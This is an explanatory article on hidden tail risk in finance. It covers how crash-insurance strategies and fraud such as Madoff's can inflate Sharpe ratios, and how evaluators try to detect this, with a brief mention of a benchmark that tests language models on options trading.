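# Hidden tail risk in finance, and what it implies for economic activity run by AI systems

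## Why can a long record of good returns hide a large risk?

Tail risk is the risk of a rare loss far larger than an investment's ordinary ups and downs. The name comes from the graph of a probability distribution, where the thin outer ends, or tails, represent extreme outcomes. *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan, 2005) uses the term for risks that have a small probability of causing severe damage and pay generously the rest of the time. Rajan, then head of research at the International Monetary Fund, argued that fund managers can conceal these risks more easily than most other risks because investors see only periodic reports.

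Hidden tail risk is tail risk that does not show in the track record or measures that evaluators use to judge a strategy or product. Evaluators are those who make decisions based on results, such as investors choosing among funds, bank risk managers, rating agencies, lenders and regulators. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) models fund managers who may pass up genuinely profitable trades and take on hidden tail risk instead, because it makes them look more skilled for a while. AI researchers have also examined this pattern. For example, *LiveOption* (2026) tests language models on trading financial options and counts rare extreme results separately, although most of the extreme results in that test were gains.

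### The basic measures

An investment's return is its gain or loss over a period, as a percentage of the money put in. Evaluators usually subtract the safe rate, which is what a government bond would have paid, to get the excess return. The Sharpe ratio is the average excess return divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns, which measures how far they typically stray from their average. A fund that beats the safe rate by 8 percentage points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 16 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (Pav, 2026) calls the ratio the most widely used statistic for evaluating and comparing trading strategies.

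Two funds can have the same average return and standard deviation even though one moves up and down every month and the other gains a little every month until it collapses. They differ in skew, which measures how lopsided a distribution is. Returns have negative skew when they consist of many small gains and a few very large losses.

An insurer's profits follow this pattern, and so do the profits from selling put options, which work much like insurance. A put option pays its holder if a price falls below a set level. The buyer pays a premium, which the seller keeps as profit if the price stays above that level. In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, Lo (2001) used the standard Black–Scholes option-pricing formula to value a guarantee against losing more than 20% in a year on a very volatile fund, with an expected annual return of 10% and a standard deviation of 75%. The guarantee was worth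 15.4% of the fund's assets. Someone who sells such guarantees earns a steady income until a year when they have to pay out.

Leverage is exposure larger than the investor's own money, obtained by borrowing or through derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else). Ignoring interest, an investor who puts up $10, borrows $90 and buys $100 of bonds earns 10% if the bonds rise 1% and loses the whole $10 if they fall 10%. The $10 is the investor's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before lenders do. The prudent amount of capital depends on how large the losses can get, so a lender who underestimates the tail will accept too little capital.

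### A strategy that gains 1% a month

Suppose a manager finds a position that earns 0.1% a month more than the cost of borrowing, with a 1-in-100 chance each month of losing 9.9%. Tenfold leverage turns it into a strategy that gains 1% a month over the safe rate and has a 1-in-100 monthly chance of losing 99%. Its expected excess return is

0.99 × 1% − 0.01 × 99% = 0.

On average, investors would do just as well in government bonds, but few of them would guess this from the results. The chance of avoiding the loss for five years is 0.99 to the power of 60, or about 55%, and the chance of avoiding it for ten years is about 30%. So out of 100 managers who follow the strategy, about 55 can show five years of unbroken gains that compound to 82% above the safe rate. About 30 can show ten such years, in which their clients' money has more than tripled relative to the safe rate.

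The strategy's true standard deviation is about 10% a month, its true Sharpe ratio is zero and its skew is close to −10. Nobody can compute these figures from a record that doesn't yet include the loss. If the monthly gains have a standard deviation of 1%, a surviving manager's record has a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 3.5. By Lo's figures, the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, had a ratio of 0.98 between 1992 and 1999, which were very good years for shares.

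The example reflects a general result. In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) proved that a manager without any skill can produce any run of excess returns he likes, with a probability of at least one divided by the compounded gain. They studied hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds that often do not disclose their positions. Suppose a fund holds $100 and its manager wants to report a 1% gain. He sells 101 options, each of which pays its buyer $1 if the stock market falls below a certain level before the end of the month. He chooses the level so that each option sells for just under one cent, which brings in $1 in total. The fund now holds $101. If the market falls below that level, paying the buyers takes all of the $101. Otherwise, the manager reports $101 plus interest.

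Under the paper's assumptions, the probability of the bad outcome is no higher than the price of the option. The fund's chance of surviving sixty months is therefore at least 1/1.01⁶⁰, which is again 55%. Foster and Young put the figure at 38.6% for a manager who wants to beat the safe rate by 10% a year for ten years. He does not need to know how a talented manager would have earned the same returns.

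### Bad luck, insurance and fraud

The 45 managers who crash within five years have had bad luck, but the other 55 took the same risk every month. Hidden tail risk is part of the strategy before any loss occurs, and a clean record does not remove it. An investor in an ordinary share index who loses a third of their money in a crash has also had bad luck, but could have seen that risk in decades of published prices, which include earlier crashes.

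Selling protection against disasters can also be a respectable business. Lo points to catastrophe reinsurers, which insure other insurers against events such as hurricanes. They take on tail risk deliberately, know the likely losses for each type of catastrophe, and hold capital to match. A manager could run the 1%-a-month strategy the same way, by describing it to clients as crash insurance and letting them decide how much of the risk they could bear. Few clients would want any of it, because the strategy's expected excess return is zero.

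Fraud requires a false record or a false statement, and in the example every reported gain is real. A manager who knows about the crash risk and denies it commits fraud, but one who has mistaken a run of luck for talent does not. Foster and Young remark that the outcome for investors is essentially the same either way. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, repeat the names "crooks of randomness" and "fooled of randomness" for the two types. They argue that making people share in the losses restrains the crooks fairly quickly, but works on the fooled only in the long run, by driving them out of business.

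### Why the record misleads

The most obvious reason is that even a long record covers too few years to estimate the probability of a rare disaster accurately. If a disaster has probability *p* in any year, we can estimate *p* by the share of past years in which it happened. After *T* years, the standard error of that estimate, its typical distance from the truth, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*T*). In Lo's example, an observer who wants to estimate a yearly probability of 5% with a standard error of one percentage point needs 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or 475, years of data. Even then, the observer could say only that the probability probably lies between 3% and 7%.

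In the 1%-a-month example, small differences in the chance of a crash decide whether the strategy is worth having. If the monthly chance is 0.5% rather than 1%, the strategy beats the safe rate by an average of half a percent a month, and if it is 1.5%, the strategy trails the safe rate by the same amount. The chance of going five years without a crash is 74% in the good case and 40% in the bad one. An evaluator who initially thought the two cases equally likely should, after five years without a crash, put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favor of the good case, which is hardly enough evidence to justify investing a pension fund in the strategy.

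Lo raised the point as an objection to value-at-risk, a popular risk measure that depends on tail probabilities. He also considered the usual workaround, which is to assume that returns follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, so that an analyst needs only their average and standard deviation. But hedge-fund returns are far from normal. For a survivor's record in the example, with an average of 1% and a standard deviation of 1%, the assumption puts the 99% loss a hundred standard deviations below the average, so any analyst who relied on it would ignore the possibility of that loss.

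*Tail Risk and Short-Term Capital Management*, a set of course notes, shows how much a few months can change a fund's record. Its simulated fund, much like Lo's imaginary one, sells put options every month, in a simulation that runs up to October 2025. The fund goes bust three times, in August 1998, October 2008 and March 2020. Its Sharpe ratio is 1.50 without those three months and −0.13 with them. The skew of the remaining months is already −8.3, so an evaluator who also checked skew would have had a warning, though a clean record in the 1%-a-month example contains no such warning.

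Evaluators also usually study the managers with the best results, which adds a second source of error. Lo imagines a group of managers with no skill, whose performance statistic (excess return divided by its standard deviation) is pure chance, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The expected top score is 1.16 in a group of five such managers, 1.54 in a group of ten and about 2.04 in a group of 30. The top score also varies less as the group grows. Its standard deviation drops from 1.00 for a single manager to 0.50 for the best of 30, which makes the winners look more reliable than they are. These figures apply to a single period, such as one year. Luck partly averages out over longer records, and over five years the best of 30 unskilled managers would show a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 0.9.

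Statisticians have devised corrections for this. Pav tested several in simulations, and the James–Stein estimator, which pulls the winner's Sharpe ratio towards the average of all the candidates, did best under many realistic settings. The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado proposed in 2014, uses a threshold that rises with the number of attempts. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), after 545 trials and with 139 days of results, a trading strategy had to beat a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or roughly 4 when annualized, and none came close.

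Investors often lack the information about failures that both corrections require. Lo notes that few hedge-fund databases keep the histories of funds that have shut down, partly for legal reasons and partly because users want managers they can still hire. A correction for luck also cannot account for a crash that has not happened. The deflated ratio adjusts only for skew already in the returns, and Pav's simulations draw returns from a normal distribution, which has no skew.

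Watching many managers can make up for the shortage of years if their crashes are independent. If 100 such managers run the 1%-a-month strategy for five years, they yield about 4,500 manager-months of evidence, and the standard error of the estimated crash probability falls to about 0.15 percentage points. Anyone who counted the crashes would soon see that the strategy was worthless. But if a single event would make all the managers crash, their 100 records contain no more information about the crash than one record does.

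Ordinary statistics can easily miss such a link, and Lo built a small model to show it. Each fund's return has a part of its own, unrelated to the other funds. In any period there is also a probability of 0.001 of a shock that hits every fund alike, and the variance of this shock (its standard deviation squared) is ten times that of a fund's own fluctuations. Correlation, the usual measure of how closely two returns move together, is zero for unrelated returns and 1 for returns in perfect step. During the shock the correlation between any two funds is about 0.91. In calm periods it is close to zero. Taken over all periods together, it comes to

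0.001 / (0.001 + 0.1) = 0.0099,

or less than 1%. To raise it to 10%, the variance of the shock would have to be about a hundred times that of the funds' own fluctuations. Lo had the summer of 1998 in mind, when Russia's default on its government debt set off a rush to safe assets, and investments that had seemed unrelated fell together.

An investor who spreads money over ten managers will greatly underestimate the risk of losing it all if they wrongly assume that the managers' crashes are independent. In the 1%-a-month example, the chance of losing all ten stakes in the same month would be one in 10²⁰ if the crashes were independent, but it is one in 100 if they share a trigger.

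### Conditions to watch for

Strategies that can fool evaluators for statistical reasons attract so much money partly because managers can collect their rewards before the losses arrive. A manager who runs a strategy with a 1% chance of a large loss each month has an 89% chance of reaching the first yearly bonus without such a loss. Taleb and Sandis argue that someone who shares in the gains but not the losses, and is judged only on past performance, has reason to push risk into the left tail, where the large losses lie.

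The risk can also stay hidden because the evaluator sees only the record of returns. Investors would learn more from reading the fund's option contracts than from five years of returns. In the published version of their paper, *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, Foster and Young also conclude that postponing or reclaiming bonuses will not stop the gaming unless managers disclose their positions and strategies as well.

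Investors move their money to the funds with the best records. Foster and Young point out that an unskilled manager who imitates a skilled manager's returns attracts new clients at the same rate, until his fund fails. The fund is therefore likely to be large when it crashes, and many of the clients who bear the losses will have joined too late to share the early gains. An honest manager who really earns 0.5% a month looks mediocre next to a rival showing 1%, and may lose clients to that rival for years.

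The damage is greatest when many parties hold the same exposure. Rajan explained that managers drift into this because someone who takes the same tail risk as competitors is unlikely to fall far behind them, even if the boom ends badly. This doesn't protect their lenders, because capital that would have covered one failure has to cover all of them in the same month.

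## How does selling insurance against crashes come to look like skill?

The returns of the manager who gains 1% a month are made up, as is the manager. Lo also invented a fund, Capital Decimation Partners, but he calculated its results from real market prices between January 1992 and December 1999. The fund only sold put options on the S&P 500 each month, with strike prices (the levels below which the puts pay out) about 7% below the index.

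### A record that anyone could have had

On December 20, 1991, the index stood at 387.04 and the fund had $10 million. It sold 2,300 put contracts with a strike price of 360, expiring in March. Each contract covered 100 units of the index, so at $4.625 a unit the buyers paid about $1.06 million. A month later the index had risen to 418.86 and the same puts cost $1.125 a unit. The fund had made $805,000, or 8.1% of its capital, and it sold another 1,950 contracts. By the end of 1992 it was up 46.9%, while the index had gained 14.0%.

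Over the eight years, the fund had a Sharpe ratio of 1.94, against 0.98 for the index, and lost money in only 6 of 96 months, against 36. Each dollar grew to $27.21 in the fund and $3.67 in the index. Lo lists these results as total returns of 2,721% and 367%, but his yearly figures show that they are final values as a percentage of the starting sum.

The fund's worst months were August and September 1998, when it lost 18.3% and 16.2%, nearly a third of its value in total. It then gained 27.0% in October and 22.8% in November, and finished the year up 87.3%. A client could easily have taken this as evidence that the manager handled crises well.

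The fund could have failed on its first trade. If the index had dropped 20% by March 1992, the puts would have cost the fund $11.6 million. Even after counting the premiums, it would have lost more than its entire $10 million. The S&P 500 had fallen 22% in a single day in October 1987, according to Lleo and Ziemba's *How to Lose Money in Derivatives* (2014), but no comparable fall occurred during Lo's eight years. Econbrowser, an economics blog, points out that anyone who continues with the strategy for long enough will meet a fall that wipes out their capital.

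Option sellers can also struggle to close their positions in time, because their exposure grows as the market moves against them. Lleo and Ziemba describe this as a common trap for traders who are already losing money and hope to recover before their superiors notice. Their examples include Nick Leeson, who sold puts and calls on Japan's Nikkei index. His losses after the Kobe earthquake bankrupted his employer, Barings.

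### The same risk without any options

Investors could have seen through the first fund by looking at its positions, but Lo's second fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, would have been much harder because it holds only stocks and cash. It trades 500 stocks, and Lo lists its weekly holdings of one of them. The fund owns 7,057 shares when the price is $40. By the third week, the price has dropped to $36.50 and the fund owns 33,013 shares, which it bought with borrowed money. Four weeks later, the price is back at $39.875 and the fund owns only 5,843. To a client, the manager would seem to be buying when the price dips and selling when it recovers.

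A trader can reproduce the results of selling a put by holding shares according to a formula. A put's delta is the amount its value changes when the share price changes by $1. A put seller gains when the share price rises, as a shareholder does, so the trader can copy the seller's gains and losses by owning a number of shares set by the delta. Since the delta grows as the price falls towards the strike price, the trader has to buy on the way down and sell on the way up. Ordinary fluctuations then produce small profits, which take the place of the premium a put seller collects. In a long decline, the trader keeps adding to a losing position with borrowed money.

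Lo's fund copies the sale of a two-year put on 10 million shares with a strike price of $25. If the price fell to $25, the formula would require millions of shares, compared with the 7,057 listed in the first week. So investors can't judge the risk from even a complete list of positions. They would also need to know the rule that determines what the fund buys next, but Lo notes that managers keep their strategies secret because competitors could copy them.

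### Why the Sharpe ratio goes up

An unusually large gain raises a fund's standard deviation, just as a large loss does, so it can lower the fund's Sharpe ratio. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, illustrated this with an analyst who always knows which companies in an industry will do best over the next year. A fund that buys the better half of each industry and bets against the worse half can't have a losing year. Yet with American data from 1981 to 1999, a fund with perfect analysts in every industry would have had a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26, because its gains varied so much. In half of the industries the ratio was not much above 3, lower than the ratio of about 3.5 for the lucky survivors of the 1%-a-month strategy.

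A manager can therefore raise the Sharpe ratio by selling off the best outcomes. Selling call options does this, because they pay their holders when a price rises above a set level, and selling puts brings in more cash. Goetzmann and colleagues calculated the combination of options that gives the highest ratio for an index with an expected return of 15% a year and a standard deviation parameter of 15%, assuming a safe rate of 5% and fairly priced options. The index alone has a ratio of 0.631. Selling one type of call raises it to 0.731, also selling one type of put raises it to 0.743, and no combination can exceed 0.748.

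None of this requires skill. In the version that uses both puts and calls, the manager sells 2.58 puts with a strike price 12% below the index and 0.77 calls with a strike price 12% above it for each unit of the index the fund owns. A 37% fall in the index over the year would leave the fund with nothing. The improvement in the ratio would remain even if the evaluator had unlimited data that included every crash.

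The Sharpe ratio can even be infinite in a record without a crash. *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* (Rácz, 2019) describes a manager who puts all the money in safe assets and sells an option that expires worthless. The fund then has a gain and a standard deviation of zero.

Some managers have advertised such ratios. Goetzmann and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* report on Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that claimed the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry in 1998. The fund apparently produced that ratio in part by selling puts on American share indexes. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund. Its officials recalled hearing that the fund would earn 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets, and could lose money only if the underlying shares dropped by more than 30%.

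### A measure that is harder to manipulate

In 2007, Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch proposed a measure that a manager without special information should not be able to raise by trading. Rácz gives it as

Θ = 1/((1 − ρ)Δt) × ln[(1/T) × Σ((1 + rₜ)/(1 + fₜ))^(1 − ρ)].

Here rₜ is the fund's return in period *t*, fₜ is the safe rate, *T* is the number of periods in the sum, and Δt is the length of a period in years. The parameter ρ measures how strongly investors dislike risk, and users usually set it between 2 and 4. The result, Θ, is the risk-free yearly return above the safe rate that investors would consider as good as the fund's record.

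The exponent is what makes large losses so costly. With ρ at 3, each month's growth relative to the safe rate is raised to the power of −2. A month with a 1% gain contributes 0.98 to the sum, while a month with a 99% loss contributes 10,000. If a record of the 1%-a-month strategy covers 100 months and includes one crash, Θ is about −2,770% a year. (The measure uses continuous compounding, so it can go below −100%.)

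Like the corrections for luck, Θ is calculated only from past returns, so without the crash it comes to 11.9% a year and the fund looks excellent. The measure is manipulation-proof in the sense that selling fairly priced crash insurance doesn't raise managers' average score when those who crash are included, but it doesn't protect an evaluator who sees only a fund that hasn't crashed.

The penalty can also be small when the losses are moderate. Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, simulated returns with different amounts of skew. With ρ at 3, the measure deducts about 0.54 percentage points a month for risk from a fund with a monthly standard deviation of 6%. One more unit of negative skew raises that deduction by only about 3%, or roughly 0.2 percentage points a year. The penalty grows with the fund's volatility and with ρ.

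Another test, the "doubt ratio", estimates how much investors would have to dislike risk for a fund's record to make sense. Brown and colleagues derived it from the measure in 2010, according to Rácz. It is roughly twice the average excess return divided by the variance, plus one. They treated values above 150 as suspicious and found 34 such funds among 1,710. A fund that had so far survived using the 1%-a-month strategy would score about 200, high enough to be flagged. Capital Decimation Partners would score only about 20, because its returns were volatile enough to look normal.

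*A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) describes a test meant to account for crashes that haven't happened. The test subtracts the safe rate and the part of a fund's return that comes from moving with the market, then compounds what is left. If the manager has no skill, the expected final value of each dollar is at most $1. By Markov's inequality, the chance of reaching $20 or more is then at most one in 20. Five years of the 1%-a-month strategy turn $1 into $1.82, and a manager with no skill has at most a 55% chance of doing that well. This equals the strategy's actual chance of surviving five years, so the test doesn't make a lucky survivor look skilled.

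Even Capital Decimation Partners would fail the test at the usual 5% level, because its final value was about 18 times what the safe rate would have produced, before any adjustment for the market. But the test is also very hard to pass for managers who do have skill. Foster and colleagues applied a more powerful version to Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, and found that, under their assumptions, the probability that its record was due to chance alone was less than 0.1%. When they allowed for the possibility that they had picked the best of 500 stocks, the figure rose to 47.5%.

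### How closely do real hedge funds resemble sold puts?

Many hedge funds have similar exposures without selling any options. In merger arbitrage, for example, a fund buys shares in the target of an announced takeover and earns a small profit if the deal goes through. Deals are more likely to fail when the stock market drops, so the losses tend to come together. Funds that lend to risky companies, or buy the debts of troubled ones, also do badly when the economy deteriorates. A manager can therefore take on crash risk while thinking of the job as research into individual companies.

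Lo found signs of this in hedge-fund indexes from 1996 to 1999. When the S&P 500 rose by 1%, funds investing in emerging-market shares tended to gain only 0.16% from the move, but when it fell by 1%, they tended to lose 1.49%. *The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments* (Jurek and Stafford, 2013) cites Agarwal and Naik (2004) for evidence that many share-based hedge-fund strategies carry risks like those of selling index puts.

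Jurek and Stafford tried to reproduce the returns of hedge funds as a group between 1996 and 2010. Before fees, the funds' Sharpe ratio was about three times that of the S&P 500. Standard models assume a fund responds to market rises and falls in the same proportion. They attributed at most a third of the excess return to known risks, so the rest looked like skill. But a simple program of selling S&P 500 puts, with moderate leverage, earned the same average return. It also matched the funds' heavy losses in 1998 and 2008 and their flat results after the internet bubble burst.

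Jurek and Stafford chose the leverage to match the funds' average returns, so that match is not evidence by itself. The timing of the losses is more persuasive, and among share-based funds the method also worked well on years they had not used to choose the strategies. But put selling explained only about half of the variation in returns, and it added nothing statistically reliable once the standard models were included. Real funds were also much less aggressive than Lo's Capital Decimation Partners, which had about three and a half times the leverage of the put-selling strategy that best matched the real funds.

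### XIV and the end of the trading day

XIV, an exchange-traded note issued by the bank Credit Suisse, made it easy for ordinary investors to sell crash insurance. An exchange-traded note is a debt security that trades like a share. The VIX is an index, calculated from option prices, of how much the S&P 500 is expected to move over the next month. Traders can bet on its future level through futures contracts, and XIV was designed to return the opposite of the daily percentage change in an index of these futures. In calm markets the futures tend to lose value as they approach expiry, so XIV usually gained, and in 2017 it nearly tripled.

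On February 5, 2018, the S&P 500 fell by about 4% and the VIX rose from about 17 to 37. XIV lost about 96% of its value. Part of the reason was that products like XIV have to adjust their positions at the end of every day. Suppose one has $1 billion in assets and has sold $1 billion of VIX futures. If the futures rise by 20%, its assets fall to $800 million while its position grows to $1.2 billion. To deliver the opposite of the next day's change, it has to cut the position to $800 million by buying back $400 million of futures.

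That buying pushes prices up further. If the rise reaches 40%, the product has to buy $800 million of futures instead. Products that promise twice the daily gain on VIX futures also have to buy after a rise, in the same amount per dollar of assets. On February 5, much of the rise in the futures came around the close of trading, when these products and the banks that hedged them needed to buy at the same time. Investors could not have learned from past prices how large the effect would be, because it depended on how much money had since gone into the products.

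Credit Suisse closed XIV under a clause that let it do so after a daily loss of 80%. The note's prospectus had warned that its long-term expected value was zero, so the strategy was not concealed. Later that month, ProShares reduced the exposure of a similar fund to half the inverse of its index's daily change. Full inverse exposure returned to American exchanges in 2022 with the fund SVIX, which was still trading in April 2025, when the VIX closed above 50.

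### Structured Alpha

The Structured Alpha funds of Allianz Global Investors, part of the German insurer Allianz, invested for pension funds and other institutions. They sold options on share indexes and bought other options as protection against a crash. The funds held about $11 billion at the end of 2019, and lost more than $7 billion when markets collapsed early in the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020. The managers had bought cheaper protection than they had promised, with strike prices further below the market, so it did little until the losses were very large.

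This case became a fraud because the managers also changed the information that investors used to judge the risk. The SEC, the American securities regulator, gave an example in May 2022. In a report on how the funds would do in a market crash, someone had deleted one digit from a projected loss of about 42.15%, making it 4.15%. Allianz's American fund-management business pleaded guilty to securities fraud, and the company paid investors more than $5 billion in compensation. These clients had looked beyond the record of returns, as Lo recommends, but they relied on the manager for the risk figures.

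### When crash insurance is worth selling

Selling crash insurance can still be a sensible investment. Many people will pay extra to avoid losses during a recession, when their jobs and other savings are also at risk. So the buyer of a fairly priced put can expect to lose a little on average, and the seller can expect to earn a premium for bearing the risk, unlike the manager in the 1%-a-month example.

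Jurek and Stafford found that between 1996 and 2010, investors who put a moderate share of their money into selling index puts earned more than they needed to compensate them for the risk. Those who put in half their money generally earned about as much as they needed, because a crash would have hurt them much more.

The same reasoning makes hedge funds look less attractive to institutions that invest heavily in them. Jurek and Stafford estimate that an endowment with a large allocation needed 6.9% to 8.7% a year above the safe rate to justify the crash risk, compared with 3% or less under standard models. The funds earned a little over 6% after fees. An endowment using the standard models would have attributed at least 3% a year to its managers' skill, although the return may not have covered the risk.

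## Can evaluators catch returns that are too smooth to be true?

Bernard Madoff showed evaluators a long and remarkably smooth record, much like that of Lo's imaginary manager. Madoff was a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange who ran a large brokerage firm and also managed money for investors. Many of them came through feeder funds, which pass their clients' money on to another manager. In December 2008 he confessed that his money management business was a Ponzi scheme, in which investors receive their own money or that of later investors instead of profits. He had told clients that he bought crash insurance, but he invented his gains. Lo's manager would have earned real gains from selling such insurance until the crash.

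### What the strategy could have earned

Madoff called his strategy a split-strike conversion. He said he bought a few dozen stocks that together tracked the S&P 100, an index of large American companies, sold calls on the index, and spent the proceeds on puts. Suppose the index is at 100, the calls have a strike price of 105 and the puts 95, and both expire in a month. The calls cap the month's gain at about 5%, and the puts limit the loss to about 5%. Between those levels neither option pays anything, so the fund gains or loses whatever its stocks do.

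Most months fall between those levels. The S&P 500's monthly returns had a standard deviation of about 4% during Madoff's career as a money manager. If they followed a bell curve, roughly three in four would be between −5% and 5%. A fund that really used the strategy would therefore have had many months with losses of a few percent. The feeder fund Fairfield Sentry reported gains in 198 of 215 months and a worst month of −0.64%, according to Sherwood News.

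*Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns* (Bernard and Boyle, 2009) simulated the strategy from December 1990 to October 2008 with strike prices 5% above and below the index. It used the S&P 500, whose options trade more heavily.

| | Average yearly return | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairfield Sentry, as reported | 10.59% | 2.45% | 2.47 |
| Simulated strategy | 11.68% | 10.72% | 0.66 |
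| S&P 500 with dividends | 9.64% | 14.28% | about 0.35 |

The average return was plausible, but the simulated strategy was more than four times as volatile as Madoff's record. The simulation also overstated the return, because it priced puts and calls from the same level of expected volatility. Investors pay extra for protection against a crash, so the puts the strategy bought would have cost more in practice, and the calls it sold would have brought in less. When Bernard and Boyle allowed for this, the strategy's return fell by about five percentage points a year, to only about two points above the safe rate.

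A manager can make the strategy smoother by moving the two strike prices closer together. But if they meet, the options cancel out every movement in the shares and the fund earns exactly the safe rate. Bernard and Boyle also used a limit, derived by Goetzmann and colleagues, on the Sharpe ratio that anyone can reach with fairly priced options on an index. Over one year it is

√(e^(((μ − r)/σ)²) − 1),

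where μ is the expected return on the index, r is the safe rate and σ is the index's volatility. With values of 10%, 4% and 20%, the limit is 0.307, compared with about 0.29 for the index alone. For the limit to reach 2.47, shares would have to return about 28 percentage points a year more than the safe rate.

The remaining explanation for Madoff's returns was stock-picking. Bernard and Boyle cite a calculation by Clauss, Roncalli and Weisang that his shares would have had to beat the index by 8.5 percentage points a year, even before allowing for the true cost of puts. A manager who could pick stocks that well would have had little reason to buy so much protection against losses.

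The performance measures from the previous section give mixed results for Madoff. His record scores about 6% a year above the safe rate on the manipulation-proof measure, and the score hardly falls for investors who greatly dislike risk, because the record contains almost no losses. His doubt ratio is about 200, which is high enough to raise suspicion, but lucky survivors of the 1%-a-month strategy have the same ratio. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from the ratio whether the returns are false or the crash has yet to come.

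### Harry Markopolos's case

Harry Markopolos worked with options at the investment firm Rampart, whose marketing department wanted a product that matched Madoff's returns. He concluded that nobody could build one, and took his case to the SEC in May 2000. He sent it again with an e-mail, *Requested Files* (2001), which contains his tests of another feeder fund's record from January 1993 to March 2000.

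He first compared the returns with the market. A fund that owns shares and limits only large movements should rise and fall with the market, but the marketing document gave a figure of 0.06 for the link between the two. Madoff reported losses in 3 of 87 months, while the S&P 500 fell in 26. In August 1998, when the index fell 14.58%, he reported a gain of 0.30%.

Markopolos then checked whether enough options existed for Madoff's strategy. According to the marketing document, the calls and puts each covered an amount equal to the value of the shares. On May 2, 2000, all the outstanding S&P 100 calls on the Chicago exchange covered about $7.9 billion of shares, and the puts covered $9.5 billion. Markopolos estimated that Madoff managed $3 billion to $7 billion or more. Even at $3 billion, Madoff would have needed about a third of all the outstanding contracts, and other traders would have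 noticed. This objection would not apply if he had traded options privately with banks, but someone would still have had to take the other side of those trades.

Evaluators could also compare Madoff's reported returns with those of real funds. Gateway, a publicly traded fund with a similar strategy, returned 10.27% a year from 1993 to 1999, while Madoff reported 15.62%. Rampart's own version of the strategy had earned about two-thirds of the market's return with a third of its risk. Madoff claimed about 80% of the market's return, also with a third of its risk.

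Some of Madoff's investors believed he profited from seeing his brokerage customers' orders before he traded. Markopolos used the Black–Scholes formula to value this advantage. For an average share costing $46, a minute's notice was worth about 3 cents and fifteen minutes' notice about 12 cents, or a quarter of 1% of the share price. According to a 2006 SEC file note, Madoff typically held a position for a month, so an edge of this size could not explain steady gains of 1% to 1.5% a month.

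These tests showed that the described strategy could not have produced the returns, but they did not show what had. Markopolos admitted that he had no hard evidence of fraud. He told the SEC that Madoff might instead be extraordinarily talented or lucky, or might be earning real profits by some other method, such as trading ahead of his own customers. Markopolos was more definite in his third submission, in October 2005, which he titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud". He listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

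Investors also had warnings. One London firm asked to send in outside accountants, and Madoff's side replied that only his brother could audit the fund. The firm still invested more than $200 million because it liked the low volatility. Two other investors told Markopolos that Madoff covered their losses himself in bad months, and they seemed to find this reassuring.

### Searching thousands of funds at once

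Markopolos spent about three months gathering information on one manager. A regulator that oversees thousands of funds needs a quicker way to choose which ones to examine, and several screens use only reported returns.

One test looks for a gap just below zero in the distribution of reported returns. If managers report honestly, gains of a fraction of a percent should be about as common as losses of the same size. In *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?*, Bollen and Pool found far more small gains than small losses. The gap did not appear in funds that held easily traded assets, or in the three months before an audit, which suggests that some managers report small losses as gains when nobody can easily check. InvestmentNews' *Hedge fund fudging scrutinized* reports that about 10% of the firms Bollen and Pool studied had distorted returns. This is a much smaller offense than a Ponzi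 scheme, but they warned that it may be a sign of more serious misconduct.

Another screen uses serial correlation, the correlation between a fund's return in one month and its return in the next. A manager who spreads a loss over several months makes each bad month resemble the one before it. If he reports gains at once but delays losses, the correlation will be stronger after bad months than after good ones. Bollen and Pool (2008), in *Conditional Return Smoothing in the Hedge Fund Industry*, found that this pattern tended to precede fraud charges. The pattern was also related to the size and volatility of investors' cash flows, which fits the idea that managers smooth returns when they fear clients will leave.

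*Suspicious Patterns in Hedge Fund Returns and the Risk of Fraud* (Bollen and Pool, 2012) tested such flags by comparing 195 problem funds, which had faced SEC enforcement actions or investor lawsuits, with 8,575 others. One flag is the lack of a statistical relation between a fund's returns and the markets in which it might invest. According to Vanderbilt University's *Study Supports SEC Approach to Detecting Hedge Fund Fraud*, 51% of the funds charged with reporting violations had this flag, as did 23% of the non-problem funds.

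Those rates would produce many false alarms. If the flag caught 51% of all 195 problem funds, it would find 99 of them, along with about 1,970 funds with no known problems. Only about one flagged fund in 21 would be a known problem, compared with one in 45 in the whole sample. Bollen replies in Vanderbilt University's *How to Catch a Hedge Fund Cheater* (2011) that some of the other funds may be undetected frauds. That is possible, but most of the 1,970 would have to be frauds before an evaluator could treat the flag as proof.

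A flag can still be a reason to look further. In 2009 an industry newsletter described the returns of AIJ Investment Advisors, a Japanese firm, as "unnaturally stable". The firm claimed to have earned its clients 241% since 2002. Vanderbilt University's *Do not ignore signs of hedge fund fraud* (2012) reports that by 2012 some people were calling the firm "the Japanese Bernard Madoff".

### Smooth returns without fraud

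Serial correlation also has an innocent explanation. An office building or a loan to a private company may go years without a sale, so the fund that owns it relies on appraisals. Appraisers look at past valuations and at recent sales of similar assets, and these take time to reflect a change in the market. The fund's reported value therefore moves more slowly than the price its assets would sell for.

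Getmansky, Lo and Makarov described this in 2004 with a simple formula:

Rₜ(reported) = θ₀Rₜ + θ₁Rₜ₋₁ + … + θₖRₜ₋ₖ.

Here Rₜ is the true return in month *t*, and the weights θ add up to 1. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the fund's assets lose 10% in one month and then stay level, it reports losses of 5%, 3% and 2% over three months. Its average return over a long period does not change. But if true returns are unrelated from month to month, the reported standard deviation is the true one multiplied by

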